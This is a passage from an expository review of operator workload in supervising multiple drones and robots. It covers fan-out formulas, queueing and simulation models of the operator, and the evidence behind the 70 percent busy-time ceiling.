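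A more serious problem with judging such a system by its waiting time is that this measure doesn't count mistaken strikes. The simulated commanders cancelled some strikes during the sessions, but operators still destroyed eight cancelled targets across the 24 sessions, seven of them in the busier sessions. More of these errors occurred with manual and super active support than with the other two types, but eight errors are too few to establish a difference. Mitchell and colleagues thought that super active users had become complacent and let the software fire without watching it closely enough. These users did correctly stop 13 armings or firings, but they used the veto box for only five and took the longer route of removing the target from the aircraft's plan for the other eight.

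A mistaken strike has little effect on the capacity predicted by the corrected formula. Arming and firing counted as waiting but together took only about 10 seconds, whereas a missed target counted as 30 seconds. An aircraft that destroyed the wrong target could therefore reduce predicted capacity less than one that failed to fire. An analyst who relies on waiting time alone may recommend a larger fleet because the software acts quickly, even if the operator has stopped checking what it does.

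### How far to trust the predictions

Each level of support had only three participants, so one unusually good or bad performer could substantially change a group's average. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalize. The evidence that unnoticed waiting was the largest component is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the four aids, because it draws on all 12 participants and holds in both sessions.

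The participants were also beginners. Mitchell and colleagues expected more training and a better interface to reduce unnoticed waiting, though they thought it would remain the largest component of waiting time. They concluded that the need to stay aware of events will always limit how many vehicles a person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. One simulated task is a narrow basis for such a general claim, particularly because the operator had to do all the replanning even in the most automated condition.

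Another difficulty is that every participant supervised exactly four aircraft. The researchers used waits measured with four to calculate a capacity that might be two or six, but the waits would change with the size of the fleet, because a single drone never queues behind another and queues lengthen as drones are added. The researchers did not test their predictions by having participants supervise the predicted number of aircraft.

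The analyst therefore needs a separate wait time for each fleet size, as with interaction time. Suppose the imaginary drone's 20-second wait came from trials with five drones. The corrected fan-out of 3.5 shows that five are too many, but not that the limit is three. If the wait with four drones were 13 seconds, the formula would give 100/33 + 1 = 4.03, and one operator could just manage four.

Averages also don't show when vehicles wait. An average of twenty seconds per round could come from a short delay every round or a long one during a single crisis. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted fan-out into a model that predicts supervision failures as the workload changes. Such a model is more useful than a fixed capacity for a system that must warn an operator during a mission.

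### Finding the best number instead of the largest

How much harm a wait does depends on when it occurs. In the four-aircraft experiment, the original plans brought each aircraft to its target 30 seconds early, so a 20-second delay on the way did no harm, but a one-minute delay meant the aircraft missed its target.

In *Predicting Operator Capacity for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings, Nehme and colleagues (2007) extended the work on waiting with a model that relates operator performance to mission cost and complexity. The analyst uses the model to look for the number of vehicles that gives the best mission performance, which may differ from the largest number the operator can keep above a performance threshold.

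The imaginary drone shows how the two can differ. Suppose each drone earns 10 points for an hour of flight. The table compares a mission that loses 20 points for every drone-hour of waiting with one that loses 60, using invented but plausible waits for each fleet size.

| Drones | Wait per round (s) | Corrected fan-out | Score when waiting costs 20 | Score when waiting costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
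| 2 | 3 | 5.3 | 19 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.6 | 26 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 | 4.0 | 32 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.5 | 36 | 7 |
| 6 | 28 | 3.1 | 37 | −8 |
| 7 | 39 | 2.7 | 36 | −33 |

The corrected formula allows four drones in either mission. Six drones give the best score when waiting does little harm, as it might in a search of empty farmland, because the extra searching is worth more than the delays. When waiting does a lot of harm, as it might near air defences, the best number is three, and adding a fourth would be feasible but would make the mission worse.

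The answer now depends on the points someone chooses to assign to each outcome. In Mitchell and colleagues' scoring system for the four-aircraft experiment, destroying a target of average value earned 45 points and destroying a cancelled one lost 45, so one correct strike made up for one mistaken strike. A commander who feared hitting friendly troops would set a much higher penalty, and if mistakes became more frequent as the fleet grew, the best number of aircraft would be smaller.

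## Modelling the operator as a queue

The corrected fan-out formula requires a separate wait time for each fleet size, and measuring them all would take many experiments. An analyst can instead use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how long vehicles wait for a busy operator. In the simplest case, this requires only the fleet size and the neglect and interaction times already measured.

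### Arrivals, service times and the order of service

A queueing model treats the operator as a server and the vehicles' requests for attention as arriving customers. The analyst specifies how often requests arrive, how long the operator takes to handle each one (the service time) and the order in which the operator handles waiting requests (the queue discipline). The model then gives the operator's busy time and the average wait.

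Queues form because calls arrive irregularly. The six hypothetical drones would avoid waiting only if their calls were evenly spaced and each took exactly 20 seconds. Real calls bunch together, and an operator cannot use a quiet minute to handle calls that have not yet arrived.

In a single-server model, the operator attends to only one request at a time. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, notes that earlier researchers had used such models for air traffic controllers and for pilots monitoring their instruments. Other researchers have successfully modelled perceptual work, such as driving, with several servers working in parallel.

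### Why a waiting vehicle cannot call again

Modelling an operator who supervises a fleet of drones requires a finite-source queue, in which a fixed number of vehicles generate all the requests for help. A drone that is already waiting cannot join the queue again, so the more drones are waiting, the fewer are left to request help. In the most familiar queueing models, by contrast, new customers keep arriving however long the line is, as in a shop. Engineers often call the finite-source queue the machine repairman model, after a technician who repairs a fixed set of machines.

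The predicted wait depends heavily on the choice of model. A drone that never has to wait calls once every 120 seconds, so five of them would produce a call every 24 seconds. If calls kept arriving at that rate regardless of the queue, the average wait would be 100 seconds, and with six drones the queue would grow without limit. The finite-source model gives average waits of 20 seconds for five drones and 28 seconds for six.

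*Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot-training system that works this way. The robots carry out the easy parts of a task themselves and ask a person to steer them through the difficult parts. At any moment, each robot is under software control, waiting for the person, or under the person's control. In a pilot study, 15 people recorded 431 demonstrations of a coffee-making task with this system and 168 with conventional remote control, in the same amount of time. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of the queue, because the software was also doing part of each task.

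### Calculating how often the operator is idle

Of N vehicles, let k be the number that need attention at a given moment, including the one the operator is working on. Each of the other N − k runs by itself for a random time that averages NT before it needs attention. The operator takes a random time that averages IT to deal with each vehicle that needs attention.

The standard calculation assumes that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones are rare. Under this assumption, a drone that has run for 90 seconds is no more likely to need attention in the next second than one the operator has just left.

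When k vehicles need attention, new calls arrive at a rate of (N − k)/NT, and the operator completes interactions at a rate of 1/IT. Over a long mission, the number needing attention must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls from k + 1 to k. If P(k) is the share of time in which k vehicles need attention, then:

P(k) × (N − k)/NT = P(k+1) × 1/IT

Rearranging this gives each share in terms of the one before it:

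P(k+1) = (N − k) × (IT/NT) × P(k)

Starting from P0, the share of time in which no vehicle needs attention, and applying this rule k times gives:

P(k) = [N!/(N − k)!] × (IT/NT)^k × P0

The shares must add up to 1, so:

P0 = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − k)!] × (IT/NT)^k, summed over k from 0 to N

For four hypothetical drones with an IT/NT of 0.2, the five terms of the sum are 1, 0.8, 0.48, 0.192 and 0.038. They add up to 2.51, so P0 is 1/2.51, or 0.40. The operator is therefore idle 40 percent of the time and busy 60 percent.

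The remaining results follow from the busy time, B = 1 − P0:

Average number of vehicles working = B × NT/IT

Average wait = N × IT/B − NT − IT

An operator who is busy 60 percent of the time and spends 20 seconds on each call completes one call about every 33 seconds. With four drones, each gets a turn about every 133 seconds. In that time, the drone works for 100 seconds, receives attention for 20 and waits for about 13.

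### Results for the imaginary drone

The table gives these results for fleets of one to seven drones. The last column shows the fan-out that Cummings and Mitchell's corrected formula gives for each wait.

| Drones | Busy time | Average wait (s) | Drones working | Corrected fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 32% | 3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 47% | 8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 13 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
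| 5 | 72% | 20 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 28 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 88% | 39 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

The corrected formula gives the same fleet size that produced the wait only when the fleet has about four drones. For a fleet of six, which the uncorrected formula allows, the corrected formula gives about three.

This test is strict because the formula adds up overlapping waits and interactions as if they happened one after another. For each of four drones, the other three add 33 seconds apiece, which totals 99 of the 100 seconds available, even though the operator is idle 40 percent of the time.

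Each extra drone raises the average number working, but by less than the one before. The fourth adds about 0.7 and the seventh about 0.4. The average can't exceed five, because the operator can restart only one drone every 20 seconds and each then runs for 100 seconds. The model gives no maximum fleet size, so the analyst has to decide how much waiting or operator busy time is acceptable. A 70 percent ceiling on busy time, for instance, would rule out the fifth drone.

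An operator with plenty of free time can still keep vehicles waiting. With four drones, 47 percent of calls come while the operator is busy with another drone, and those calls wait 28 seconds on average. All four drones need attention at once for an average of about 55 seconds per hour.

These averages hold for any distribution of neglect times, provided that the mean is right and the drones need attention independently of one another. But they depend on how interaction times are distributed, so waits would be shorter than the table shows if every interaction took close to 20 seconds, and longer if a few took several minutes. Independence is often the weaker assumption, since a storm or a newly discovered missile site can affect several aircraft at once.

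The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every call immediately. In the four-aircraft experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, most waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed, so the calculation accounts for only a small part of the measured delay.

### Sharing a fleet between operators

Two operators who share a fleet can handle more vehicles than two who work separately, because a vehicle then waits only if both are busy. Morgansen and a co-author (2012) modelled pooled operators and predicted that each could handle up to 50 percent more vehicles than with single-server queues.

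Sharing the work gives a smaller gain with the imaginary drone. When two people supervise four drones each, a drone that calls an operator waits 13 seconds on average. If they share all eight, the average wait falls to 6 seconds. They could share ten drones, which is five per person, and still keep the average wait below 12 seconds.

This arithmetic assumes that either person can help any drone in the same 20 seconds. An operator who has not been following a drone will probably need longer to understand its situation. If sharing raised the interaction time by several seconds, much of the gain would disappear.

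### Simulating a mixed fleet

A formula becomes unwieldy when the vehicles differ, one vehicle can have several kinds of problem, or some calls take priority over others. Analysts then use discrete-event simulation, a computer model that steps from one event to the next and skips the time between them.

Suppose drone A calls at time zero, and the program draws an interaction time of 26 seconds at random. Drone B calls at 12 seconds and joins the queue. At 26 seconds, drone A resumes its search, and the program draws a neglect time of 85 seconds, so it schedules A's next call at 111 seconds. The operator turns to drone B, which has waited 14 seconds. The program repeats these steps until the mission ends, then simulates the mission thousands of times and averages the results.

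Nehme built a simulation of this kind for mixed fleets, with events from three sources. Vehicles generate some events, as when one reaches a target and a person must examine the picture. Operators generate others by choosing to improve a plan that is already workable. The environment generates the rest, such as a new threat across a vehicle's path.

Nehme applies the rule of the finite-source queue to most vehicle events, but separately for each kind of event. A drone cannot deliver a second picture for analysis until the operator has dealt with the first, but while it waits it can still run into a threat area and need a new route. The analyst therefore needs a neglect time for each kind of event, rather than one for the whole vehicle as in the simple model. Threats that arise independently of the operator's actions follow an ordinary arrival process, so one may appear while another is still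 waiting.

The analyst supplies a distribution of service times for each kind of event. These times include the time the operator spends deciding what to do and switching between tasks. The analyst also chooses the operator's attention strategy, which can be to take events in the order they arrive or to take the most important first. Under either strategy, the simulated operator always finishes the current task before starting another.

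With these inputs, a designer can test how the mix of tasks affects delay. Nehme found that waits increased as service times became more varied, even when the operator's total workload stayed the same, and that the effect was harmful when the variation exceeded 40 percent. This happens because a long task delays all the short ones behind it.

### Adding the time it takes to notice a problem

Nehme also included the delay before the operator notices an event. He assumed that this delay follows a U-shaped curve and is longest when the operator has been either very busy or mostly idle. He took the idea from the Yerkes–Dodson relationship in psychology, according to which people perform best at moderate arousal.

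The program adds this delay to the time before the event reaches the operator's queue:

z′ = z + y(ρ)

Here z is the time from the end of one interaction to the next event of that kind, ρ is the operator's recent busy time, and y(ρ) is the noticing delay at that level.

If an operator supervising four of the imaginary drones takes 30 seconds to notice each call, the operator's busy time falls from 60 to 50 percent and the wait in the queue from 13 to 10 seconds, because calls reach the operator less often. But each drone now waits a total of 40 seconds per round, and the average number working falls from 3.0 to 2.5. An analyst who looked only at the busy time and the queue would wrongly conclude that the operator was coping better.

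### Testing the simulation against people

To test the model, Nehme ran an online experiment in which 74 people each supervised five simulated vehicles for ten minutes. They had to find objects in video images, steer vehicles around threat areas and send them to closer targets where possible. He compared three teams:

| Team | Medium-altitude aircraft | Underwater vehicles | High-altitude aircraft | Participants |
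|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Two types | 3 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Three types | 2 | 2 | 1 | 23 |

Nehme first ran 5,000 simulated missions using the event rates and service times from each team's data. The simulated averages for score, waiting time and busy time all fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the human results. The model's structure can therefore reproduce the behaviour of a system whose inputs are known, but this is a weaker test than predicting the behaviour of a new system.

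He then used the data from the team with two types of vehicle to predict the results of the other two teams. The predictions for the uniform team also fell within the confidence intervals. Those for the team with three types were less accurate, underestimating busy time and overestimating the score. Operators of that team had less to do and averaged 27.6 seconds on each visual search, compared with 24.4 seconds for the team with two types. They also tended to prioritise searches over changes to the plan, whereas the simulated operator did the opposite.

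The model nevertheless predicted that team's waiting time accurately, because these two errors cancelled out. The shorter service times made the predicted waits too short, and the wrong task order made them too long. A model can therefore predict the average wait correctly while misrepresenting what the operator is doing.

Nehme also tested the model against an older experiment in which people supervised two, four, six or eight ground vehicles searching a maze. In the half of the conditions that gave operators full decision support, the simulated scores fell within the confidence intervals at every fleet size, and so did busy time except with two vehicles. The model was less accurate without decision support, and its score for two vehicles was 1.6 standard deviations too low. It did not capture the extra work that people with small fleets had made for themselves by changing plans more often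 than necessary.

The noticing delay improved the fit to the older experiment. Without it, the simulation gave scores and busy times too high for four, six and eight vehicles. The best of the three delay curves Nehme tried had no delay when the operator was busy 30 to 70 percent of the time, and delays outside that range. He had chosen the curve's height to minimize the error on the same data, so some improvement was to be expected.

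His own experiment checked this more directly by measuring how long people took to react when a threat area appeared across a vehicle's path. In all three teams, people reacted more slowly when they were busy 80 to 90 percent of the time than at some lower levels. Reactions were also slow at 30 to 40 percent in the team with two types of vehicle, but the trend ran the other way in the team with three. The evidence that overload slows reactions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that having too little to do slows them, at least in a ten-minute session that gave people little time to become bored.

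In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) also reported that waits were longer when operators' busy time was high, and that including this relationship made the simulation more accurate at reproducing data and predicting the results of other teams. Like Nehme's thesis, the paper draws on an experiment with 74 participants, so the two probably rest on the same evidence.

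In Nehme's further tests, errors in the estimated service times affected the model's results more than equal percentage errors in the arrival times, and average waits were the most sensitive result. The simulated missions also varied less than the real ones in score and waiting time, partly because every simulated operator followed the same strategy. An analyst therefore cannot rely on the model's spread of results to predict how the slowest operator in ten would perform.

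### Networks of queues and overlapping tasks

In some missions, an operator's work depends less on the size of the fleet than on what the enemy does. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a model from the US Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center Pacific. The model uses a modified version of the simulation from Nehme's experiment, in which one operator defends an oil platform with aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. Surface vessels identify unknown contacts, and underwater vehicles attack those the operator judges hostile.

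The Navy team treated the vehicles and software agents as servers too, so a task can pass through several queues. A contact may wait for a surface vessel to reach it, then for the operator to look at the picture, then for an underwater vehicle. A designer can then see whether the delay comes from the operator or from a shortage of vehicles. The network is also open, meaning tasks enter from outside and leave when complete. New attackers can therefore keep arriving while the operator is behind, and the queue can grow beyond the number of vehicles. The article explains how to build the model but gives no results, so it does not estimate how many vehicles the operator could supervise.

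McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, simulated a US Air Force pilot in charge of one to four MQ-1B Predators. In their model, the pilot does overlapping tasks together instead of queueing them one behind another, and the workload score rises according to how much the tasks compete for the same mental resources. After getting feedback from active drone pilots, they set a threshold of 60 on this score, which is not a percentage of time. Above that threshold, performance might suffer over extended periods.

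With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the score was below 25 91 percent of the time and never reached the threshold. Conflicts between tasks increased quickly with three or more aircraft. With four, the score exceeded the threshold 21 percent of the time even on quiet missions, and it regularly passed 100 during more demanding events. Overlapping tasks and communications caused much of this load, and McGrogan and Schneider concluded that pilots would need relief from both before one person could control several Predators effectively.

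In a queueing model, the same problem would appear as longer waits. If radio calls and other interruptions raise the imaginary drone's interaction time from 20 to 25 seconds, the busy time of an operator with four drones rises from 60 to 69 percent and the average wait from 13 to 20 seconds. That is the same wait as with five drones and no interruptions. The better kind of model for a system depends on whether its operators postpone tasks when busy or try to do several at once. The Predator figures also come from a simulation, and nobody in the study flew four aircraft.

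### When recent work changes the operator's speed

In Nehme's model, a heavy or light workload makes the operator slower to notice an event. Workload may also change how fast the operator works. Savla and Frazzoli (2009) studied a queue in which the service time depends on how busy the server has been, in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*. They based it on the same idea about mental arousal. Siew (2011) explains in *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues* that arousal rises while a person is working on a task and falls otherwise.

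A simple way to track recent work is to use an average that gives less weight to the past:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

Here x is the operator's recent workload, b is 1 when the operator is working and 0 when idle, and τ sets how quickly the influence of earlier activity decays. If τ is five minutes, x rises from 0 to 0.63 when a rested operator works for five minutes without a break, then falls to 0.23 after five minutes of rest.

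Rest can increase the number of tasks an operator completes if long spells of work slow the operator down enough. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds per task when busy 70 percent of the time, but 30 seconds when working without a break. The operator then completes 2.1 tasks a minute with rest and 2.0 without it.

This changes what software should do when a task arrives and the operator is free. The usual approach is to present the task at once. Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, concentrated on threshold policies, under which the software releases a task only when the operator's state is below a set level. After a long run of tasks, the operator would get a short rest even if more were waiting.

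Savla and Frazzoli (2010) define the aim of such policies as keeping the queue from growing without limit at the highest possible rate of arrivals. They assume that tasks arrive at regular intervals. Their model suits an operator examining a steady stream of images better than one supervising a handful of drones, where the queue can never be longer than the fleet and the main concern is how long each drone waits.

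Holding a task back also adds to its delay. An image of an empty road can wait a minute with little harm, but an aircraft flying towards a missile site cannot, and a request to approve a weapon engagement may expire while the software holds it. A practical system would have to let urgent tasks through and hold back only those that lose little by waiting.

The curve relating workload to speed also has to come from measurements, and it may differ between people and tasks. The slower searches in Nehme's least busy team fit the idea that people work more slowly when they have less to do. He cautioned that his experiment could not establish the cause, and participants may have taken more care because they had the time.

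### A 2026 estimate for ten robots

The robots in the robot-learning study *Reverse to Advance* practise a task and then undo it to prepare for the next attempt, and a person steps in when the undoing fails. The study's estimate for ten robots multiplies the share of time that one robot needed help by the number of robots:

Busy time = N × intervention time / running time

The table gives the measured times for one robot and the resulting busy time for ten. The last column gives an estimate, from the finite-source queue with the same figures, of how often the operator would already be busy with another robot when one calls for help.

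| Task | Running time (s) | Intervention time (s) | Busy time with ten robots | Calls that find the operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 | 21 | 8.5% | 8% |
| Mouse | 1,909 | 45 | 23.6% | 21% |
| Test tube | 1,365 | 42 | 30.8% | 27% |
| Brush | 1,030 | 23 | 22.3% | 20% |

Even if the operator were busy only about 31 percent of the time, roughly one call in four would wait. The length of the wait would depend on whether the robots needed a few long interventions or many short ones, which the totals do not show. On the test-tube task, the average wait would be about 15 seconds if each robot's 42 seconds of help came as a single intervention, but less than 2 seconds if it came as ten short ones.

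Waits could be much longer if several robots raised alerts at once, which the paper's averages do not rule out. If a power cut or a change in the lighting stopped all ten robots, and each needed 42 seconds of help, the last would wait more than six minutes. The paper proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only those that are waiting for help. This might reduce the number of simultaneous alerts, but an experiment with one robot cannot show by how much.

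## Setting a limit on how busy the operator may be

The queueing model predicts how busy an operator will be with a given fleet, but someone still has to set a limit. Researchers who study uncrewed vehicles usually set it at about 70 percent of working time and expect performance to suffer beyond that. There are good reasons to keep an operator well below full load, but the evidence for setting the limit at 70 percent is much weaker.

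### Where the figure comes from

Researchers usually trace the rule to Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers, to Rouse's work in the early 1980s, and to an experiment in which US Navy personnel supervised simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. Only the Tomahawk experiment tested one person supervising many uncrewed vehicles.

Schmidt's model predicted a controller's workload from the number of tasks, their difficulty and their relative priority. Rouse applied queueing models to people who divide their attention among several tasks, such as pilots. In models of this kind, the predicted delay rises smoothly as a person spends more of their time working on tasks, with no sudden drop in performance at 70 percent. A threshold therefore has to come from a judgement about how much delay is tolerable, or from experiments that find a drop in people's performance. Borrowing a limit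 from controllers or pilots also assumes that supervising drones is a similar job.

Later papers have often taken the rule from earlier work. Hart (2010) stated in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* that performance degrades significantly when operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time, and cited earlier work for the claim. Hart's participants were busy only 11.4 percent of the time on average, so the experiment could not test it. Counting such papers as separate confirmations overstates the evidence.

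### Supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight

Early Tomahawk missiles could not change course after launch. *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management* (LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, 1995) described plans for a version with two-way communications, which would let an operator divert a missile in flight if, for example, another missile had failed and left an important target uncovered. On the prototype display, everything stayed green and blue while the strike went to plan. A yellow or red warning meant the operator had to choose among a few suggested actions.

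*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) described a later simulator for this job. One screen showed a map of the missiles and targets, and a bar showing launch, impact and fuel times. The other showed a table of which missiles the operator could redirect to which targets, and a chat window. Participants monitored the missiles and redirected them when orders and the rules of engagement required it.

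The chat window also provided measures of workload and situation awareness. Simulated superiors used it to ask questions such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest. The participant's response time indicated workload, and the correctness of the answer indicated situation awareness. Cummings considered busy time important but thought a secondary task like this gave a fuller picture of workload.

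In the experiment, 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those supervising 16 did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance. The experimenters concluded that 70 percent busy time was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance, and suggested that it might help to set staffing levels for other systems. They noted a similar pattern in air traffic control, where controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

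This is the most direct support for the rule, but it leaves much room for error. The three fleet sizes show that performance fell somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles, but not, on their own, whether the decline began at 65, 70 or 80 percent busy time. The similar numbers for missiles and aircraft do not settle the question either, because an aircraft may take much more or less of a controller's time than a missile takes of an operator's.

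It also matters which tasks keep the operator busy. Trainers repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and answering chat questions came last, yet many participants answered every question before turning to an urgent missile. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after learning that a missile needed redirecting. Chatty participants had lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Cummings called this analysis exploratory, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Still, a busy-time figure that counts both activities does not distinguish an operator who is redirecting missiles from one who is answering chat questions while an urgent missile waits. The chat questions were also used to measure workload and may have added to it.

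### How much of the limit is ordinary queueing

Delays grow steeply near full load for any server, including a machine that never tires or makes a mistake. Suppose calls arrive at random, at a steady average rate that does not depend on how many are already waiting. New targets and messages from headquarters behave roughly like this. If B is the operator's busy time as a fraction and IT the average interaction time, the average wait is:

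Wait = IT × B/(1 − B) × (1 + V²)/2

Here V is the standard deviation of interaction times divided by their mean. It is 0 if every call takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution in the queueing model. The table gives the average wait when calls take 20 seconds on average.

| Busy time | Wait if interaction times vary (V = 1) | Wait if every call takes 20 seconds (V = 0) |
|---|---|---|
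| 50% | 20 s | 10 s |
| 60% | 30 s | 15 s |
| 70% | 47 s | 23 s |
| 80% | 80 s | 40 s |
| 90% | 180 s | 90 s |
| 95% | 380 s | 190 s |

When interaction times vary, raising the operator's busy time from 60 to 70 percent adds 17 seconds to the average wait. Going from 70 to 80 percent adds another 33 seconds, and going from 80 to 90 percent adds another 100. These delays are reason enough to keep the operator well below full load, even without considering the psychological effects of a heavy workload.

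The same planner would have no reason to choose exactly 70 percent. If every call took 20 seconds, an operator could be busy 82 percent of the time and keep callers waiting no longer than one who was busy 70 percent of the time with calls of varying length. The right ceiling also depends on how much harm a delay causes.

Queueing delays are a weaker reason for a low limit on busy time when all the work comes from a small fleet, because a drone that is already waiting cannot add another request to the queue. With the imaginary drone, the average wait rises only from 20 to 28 seconds as busy time goes from 72 to 81 percent. If the operator must also handle radio calls and new targets, the wait follows something closer to the steeper curve.

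### Errors and lost awareness

A queue explains why an operator acts late, but not why the operator makes wrong choices or takes longer over each task. To show that people have a limit of their own, an experimenter has to look for wrong choices or slower work, because a drop in a score based largely on punctuality could come entirely from waiting.

Loss of situation awareness would be good evidence of a human limit, but the Tomahawk results are inconsistent. The published summary of the main results reports significantly poorer awareness with 16 missiles. Cummings's 2004 paper, apparently on the same experiment, reports no significant difference between levels of workload. The two findings may come from different comparisons. Cummings suggested that the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, or that the chat window caused some people to lose awareness.

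Clearer evidence comes from Nehme, who measured slower reactions when operators were busy 80 to 90 percent of the time. This is consistent with a limit somewhere below 80 percent, but it doesn't show that the limit is 70 percent.

Interruptions can also cause errors that have little to do with total busy time. People concentrating on one task are less likely to notice other events, and switching between tasks takes time and reduces accuracy. Cummings cites a Northwest Airlines crew in 1987 who were working through a checklist before taxiing when a controller contacted them with a new clearance. They never finished the checklist and tried to take off with the wrong flap setting, and the crash killed 154 passengers and crew. An operator who is busy for 60 percent of an hour in a few long stretches may therefore be safer than one who is busy for the same total time but constantly interrupted.

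### When the operator has too little to do

If people perform best at moderate workloads, as the Yerkes–Dodson relationship implies, a force would need to set a minimum busy time as well as a maximum. Hart tested low workloads with 30 people, who each spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software planned most of the work and prompted the operator to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

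Required tasks took only 1.87 percent of the operators' time, but the operators kept themselves busy for 11.4 percent of it. They ordered extra searches, revised plans that needed no changes and reopened the records of targets they had already identified. Total busy time did not differ significantly between the groups, even though operators with a review every ten minutes had more required work, so the experiment could neither confirm nor rule out the decline that the relationship implies at low workloads.

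Boredom was easier to see. Hart coded the video recordings of each session and found that people were distracted 44 percent of the time. They read books, used their phones, talked with their backs to the screen and sometimes slept. They gave the mission their full attention 34 percent of the time, and that share declined as the hours passed. Those who were more attentive performed better, particularly at tracking targets.

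Busier operators were better at finding and destroying targets, but their interventions made the software worse at tracking targets. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people with a moderate workload in an earlier study. Hart concluded that low workload did not necessarily reduce performance. The chance to win a $250 gift card for the best score may have kept participants more alert than they would be on a routine shift.

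Studies of other monitoring jobs give more reason for concern. Hart cites two studies in which people monitoring air traffic became slower to detect conflicts and missed more of them over just two hours. In a study of Predator operations, 92 percent of pilots reported moderate to total boredom, and their responses slowed. Hart also cites a finding that a high percentage of American controllers' errors in planning and attention occurred in simple traffic. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of their working time the controllers spent in simple traffic, since common conditions will account for many errors even if they are fairly safe.

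Long quiet periods can therefore do harm, but these findings do not establish a minimum busy time to go with the 70 percent maximum. The length of the watch may matter as much as the workload. Someone who stays alert for half an hour at 15 percent busy time may not stay alert for eight hours, and most laboratory sessions are far too short to test this.

### What an operator can do with spare capacity

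An operator can use time left over from urgent calls to return to a vehicle before its performance falls to the threshold. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied this possibility in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, using an experiment and a simulation. In the experiment, 16 people working alone and 32 working in pairs used simulated robots to clear explosives from a group of buildings. Some had only six bomb-detecting robots, while others also had eight robots for clearing mines outdoors. Both members of a pair could command any robot.

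With both types of robot, people in pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27 percent less time pressure. Each person in a pair also kept over 35 percent fewer robots working. They clearly had more time to spare, but each pair found only 30.5 mines on average, compared with 28 for a lone operator.

Whetten and colleagues attribute this to where the mines lay. Most were near the entrances to buildings, and once the robots had cleared those, the rest were scattered and hard to find. Pairs found more mines when one person took charge of most of the mine-clearing robots, with a correlation of 0.89.

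Because the task left little use for the extra capacity, the researchers turned to a simulation. Each simulated robot took a tenth of the operator's time, so a fully occupied operator could run ten. A robot's performance rose steadily while the operator attended to it and fell steadily during neglect. Total performance was highest with five robots, which left the operator 50 percent spare capacity. The operator could use that free time to raise each robot's performance well above what a fully occupied operator would have achieved. This result held whether the simulated operators spent most or only a little of their free time on the robots.

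Taken literally, the finding would cap busy time at 50 percent and limit an operator to three of the imaginary drones, but Whetten and colleagues caution that the figure depends on their assumptions. One of these strongly favours spare time. In their simulation, a robot that had received its normal amount of attention was working at only a tenth of its maximum, so extra attention could improve its performance up to tenfold. A drone on a well-planned search may already be close to its best and gain little from another visit. The simulation also left out errors and the time needed to switch between robots.

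In a further simulation, two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after the pair lost 20 percent of their performance to communicating. This is a reason to consider a second operator when extra attention substantially improves the vehicles' performance. But the comparison doubles the staff, so it does not show that the gain is worth another salary.

### Applying the limit to the imaginary drone

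Under a 70 percent ceiling, four of the imaginary drones pass, at 60 percent busy time, and five narrowly fail, at 72 percent.

Five drones exceed the ceiling by only two percentage points, which is too small a margin to rule them out. If the interaction time were 19 seconds instead of 20, five drones would take up 69 percent of the operator's time and pass, and nobody can measure interaction time that precisely. The result for four drones is more reliable, because the interaction time would have to reach about 26 seconds before they exceeded the ceiling.

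A fleet can also come in under the ceiling because its operator is slow to notice problems, since a problem adds nothing to busy time until the operator notices it. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the four-aircraft experiment by Cummings and Mitchell. Suppose an operator with five of the imaginary drones took 10 seconds to notice each call. Busy time would fall to 68 percent, which is under the ceiling, but each drone would wait 28 seconds per round instead of 20. An analyst who sets a ceiling on busy time therefore needs a separate limit on waiting.

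Hart counted operators as busy only when they had certain windows open or were dealing with a chat message, so time spent watching the map did not count. Operators gave the mission their full attention 34 percent of the time but were counted as busy only 11.4 percent of the time, so the busy-time figure leaves out most of that attention. If scanning the map counted as work, a hypothetical operator with four drones who spent another 10 percent of each hour scanning would already be at the ceiling.

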